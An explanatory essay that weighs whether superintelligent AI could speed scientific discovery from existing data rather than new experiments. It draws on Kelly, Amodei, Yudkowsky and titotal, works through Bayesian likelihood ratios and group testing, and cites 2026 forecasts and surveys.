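In *Thinkism* (2008), published on The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly criticized a popular story about superintelligence. In the story, an AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has the beginnings of nanotechnology two days later. Kelly called the mistake behind it *thinkism*, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, no AI could figure out how the human body works "simply by reading all the known scientific literature in the world".

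One of Kelly's reasons is that the necessary data often don't exist. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Another is that experiments on living things take months or years, because greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster, but someone has to check it against real cells. Kelly nevertheless expected AI to speed up science and to generate questions that no human would ask.

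Protein folding has since turned out to need less laboratory work than Kelly's argument suggests. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In principle, even the earlier measurements were unnecessary, because physicists have known the equations that determine how a protein folds since the 1920s. Someone with unlimited computing power could have calculated the structures from those equations, but the calculation needs far more computing power than anyone has.

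### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still hold it back:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells and animals
- a lack of data
- complexity, since tiny errors make chaotic systems unpredictable
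- human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Amodei therefore agrees with much of what Kelly wrote, but he guesses that such an AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Amodei's example is the 25-year wait for the CRISPR gene-editing tool, though some of that time went into necessary experiments. He thinks scientists could make hundreds more of these discoveries if they were better at connecting what is already known.

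Amodei stresses that the AI in his forecast would run experiments as well as analyze their results, so the forecast isn't about what an AI could learn from existing literature and data alone. He is very skeptical that this AI could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

### Yudkowsky's falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued the opposite in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After seven weeks, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years, and by the fifth, people understand the physics of the senders' universe well enough to roughly predict the next one.

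Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The story can't show that this is possible, because its author decided how much the pictures would reveal. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that space has three dimensions, but the 21st frame would add little to what the first 20 had shown.

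The video would also be a poor test of whether masses attract each other. In ten seconds, the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a meter apart would move each about a billionth of a meter. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times as hard. Averaging many videos would help if the breeze were random, but air flowing around two apples might always push them slightly together, and averaging would not remove that error. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, he needed a specially built balance, a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

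Yudkowsky claimed that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would confirm the theory. One commenter on titotal's post defended this claim by noting that Newton's theory and Einstein's predict almost the same motion for an apple. The video therefore favors neither, and an AI would have to choose by simplicity. The commenter suspected that Einstein's theory looks more complicated only because of how people learn physics.

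### When existing data can settle a question

Yudkowsky accepts that a single bit of evidence can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it reveals nothing about anything it isn't correlated with. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias gave the example of a video of a falling rock, which couldn't reveal human psychology because any number of alien species might equally well have filmed it.

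The general rule for two rival answers is:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | first answer) ÷ P(data | second answer)

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data under the first answer divided by their probability under the second. If the data are equally probable under both answers, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose two answers start out equally probable, and the literature contains 1,000 independent clues, each favoring the first answer by only 1.01 to 1. No scientist would pay attention to any one of them, but together they give odds of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to 1. If each clue instead favors neither answer, the odds stay even no matter how many clues there are.

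Real clues rarely all point the same way. If each clue points to the right answer 50.5 percent of the time and to the wrong one otherwise, it typically takes around 50,000 clues to reach odds of about 21,000 to 1 in favor of the right answer. No person could weigh that many, but an AI might. This is a good reason to think that the literature supports conclusions nobody has drawn.

However, the clues have to be independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they all share a flaw that would make them favor the first answer even if it were wrong. The data are then at least a tenth as probable under the second answer as under the first, so the odds can't exceed 10 to 1. A million more clues with the same possible flaw would not raise that limit, but one clue of a different kind might.

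A 2006 drug trial in London showed the danger of relying on studies that share a flaw. Doctors gave six volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six suffered organ failure. Scientists later found that certain immune cells in those monkeys lack the protein that the antibody activates, so testing more monkeys would have given the same false reassurance.

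Astronomical data have not always been enough to distinguish between theories. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century, and in 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity predicts that amount. The evidence had been in print for 56 years, but it wasn't conclusive, because an unseen planet near the sun could also have explained the shift. In 1919 astronomers photographed an eclipse to test another of general relativity's predictions, that the sun bends starlight.

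Johannes Kepler needed better data to find the shape of planetary orbits. As Tao explains in Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Tycho Brahe's observations were ten times as precise as any before them. Kepler's best circular model of Mars's orbit was off by eight arcminutes, an error too small to stand out in the older observations. A circle and an ellipse would have fitted those older observations about equally well.

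Tao also describes an apparent law that turned out to be a coincidence. Johann Bode promoted a simple formula that fitted the distances of the six known planets from the sun, and it then correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres. But Neptune was much closer to the sun than the formula predicted. With so few planets, two successful predictions weren't enough to show that the formula was a real law.

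### A drug at a dose nobody has taken

Suppose doctors have prescribed a drug at doses up to 100 milligrams and want to know whether 400 milligrams is safe. Some people inherit a slow version of the enzyme that breaks the drug down, so 100 milligrams gives them the blood level that other people would reach at 300. Suppose hospital records include 300 of these people, and none had a serious reaction. If this blood level never causes serious reactions, that result is about 20 times as likely as it would be if one person in 100 had one, but only 1.35 times as likely as it would be if one in 1,000 did.

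Reports of overdoses, animal tests and studies of similar drugs could narrow the answer further. But all of this evidence might miss a danger that begins only above the levels people have reached. For example, the liver turns part of each dose of acetaminophen, a common painkiller, into a poison, then neutralizes it with a substance it has in limited supply. Ordinary doses don't exhaust that substance, so the records of a million people taking them would look much the same whether the supply ran out at five grams or at fifteen.

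Predictions can fail badly under untried conditions. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, but it added greatly to the explosion.

Somebody would still have to be the first to take 400 milligrams, but the records could make a trial of that dose shorter and safer. In a cautious trial, doctors might raise the dose in four steps, to 150, 200, 300 and then 400 milligrams, and check for harm before each increase. The evidence from people with the slow enzyme might justify starting at 300, which would cut the trial to two steps. Doctors could also use that evidence to choose the blood test that would give the earliest warning.

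### Choosing better experiments

An AI can also save time by choosing experiments that rule out more possibilities. If exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, finding it by testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half of them, then a mixture of half of whichever group contains the active compound, and so on, takes about ten. Yudkowsky's limit on what one bit can reveal means that no intelligence could do much better than ten yes-or-no tests if all the compounds are equally likely. If an AI could first use published papers to narrow the list to eight compounds, three tests would be enough.

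The ten tests can all run at once. A researcher could number the compounds from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit, containing every compound with a 1 in that place. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the active compound's number are 1s, and the rest are 0s. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another, but it shows that experiments can take much less time even when cells don't grow any faster.

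The robot scientist Adam already worked partly this way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains that Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast, then used the results to update the probability of each.

Amodei hopes for similar savings in clinical trials, which are large mainly because most new drugs barely work. Reliably detecting a drop in deaths from 50 to 45 percent takes about 3,100 patients, while a drop from 50 to 25 percent takes a little over 100. If an AI found drugs with larger effects, they would therefore be quicker to test, although a small trial can easily miss a rare side effect.

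### Changes of mind in 2026

The year's results in mathematics persuaded some people that AI will advance much faster than they had thought. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had once asked Amodei why AI couldn't connect ideas on a large scale, and in mathematics it had begun to do so.

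Patel thinks the same ability will speed up AI research. He reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years before its publication in 2017. If so, it was valuable undiscovered knowledge. But AI researchers can test their ideas on computers, so rapid progress in their field would be little guide to how quickly anyone could test a drug.

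The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) also calls the mathematical results a real achievement, but questions whether they mean AI will soon "solve physics" or cure cancer. People gave the AI the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

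Smith (2026) is more optimistic in *A golden age of science is coming*. He argues that an AI can absorb a whole literature without decades of training, and that companies can add more AI researchers by building more chips. But the drug results he cites from Anthropic's collaborations are largely preclinical, so they don't yet show how much time AI will save in human trials.

A 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT gives some support to Kelly's side. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the 637 American and British researchers in its survey said AI saved them about seven hours a week, and that nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Many of these hypotheses may not be worth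 testing, but identifying those also takes work.

Forecasters who have seen the same results still disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50 percent chance that AI will rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gives about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

### Two unknown numbers

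Kelly, Amodei and Yudkowsky could all accept the rule about likelihood ratios. They differ on how many important questions existing data can already answer, and on how much better experiments would speed up the rest. If thinking took no time and every question originally needed the same amount of experimental work, the two numbers would combine like this:

| Questions that existing data can answer | Speedup on the remaining questions | Overall speedup |
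|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 5 times | 10 times |
| 90% | None | 10 times |

Amodei's tenfold speedup is compatible with Kelly's view that most questions in biology need experiments, but it would require those experiments to be much faster, fewer or better chosen. If Yudkowsky is right about how much evidence people waste, the amount that could be learned without new observation may be far higher than most scientists think, but his apple example doesn't establish how much.

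Both numbers probably vary greatly between fields. Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and that superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. By contrast, a biologist studying bacteria that divide every 20 minutes can test a well-chosen hypothesis overnight.
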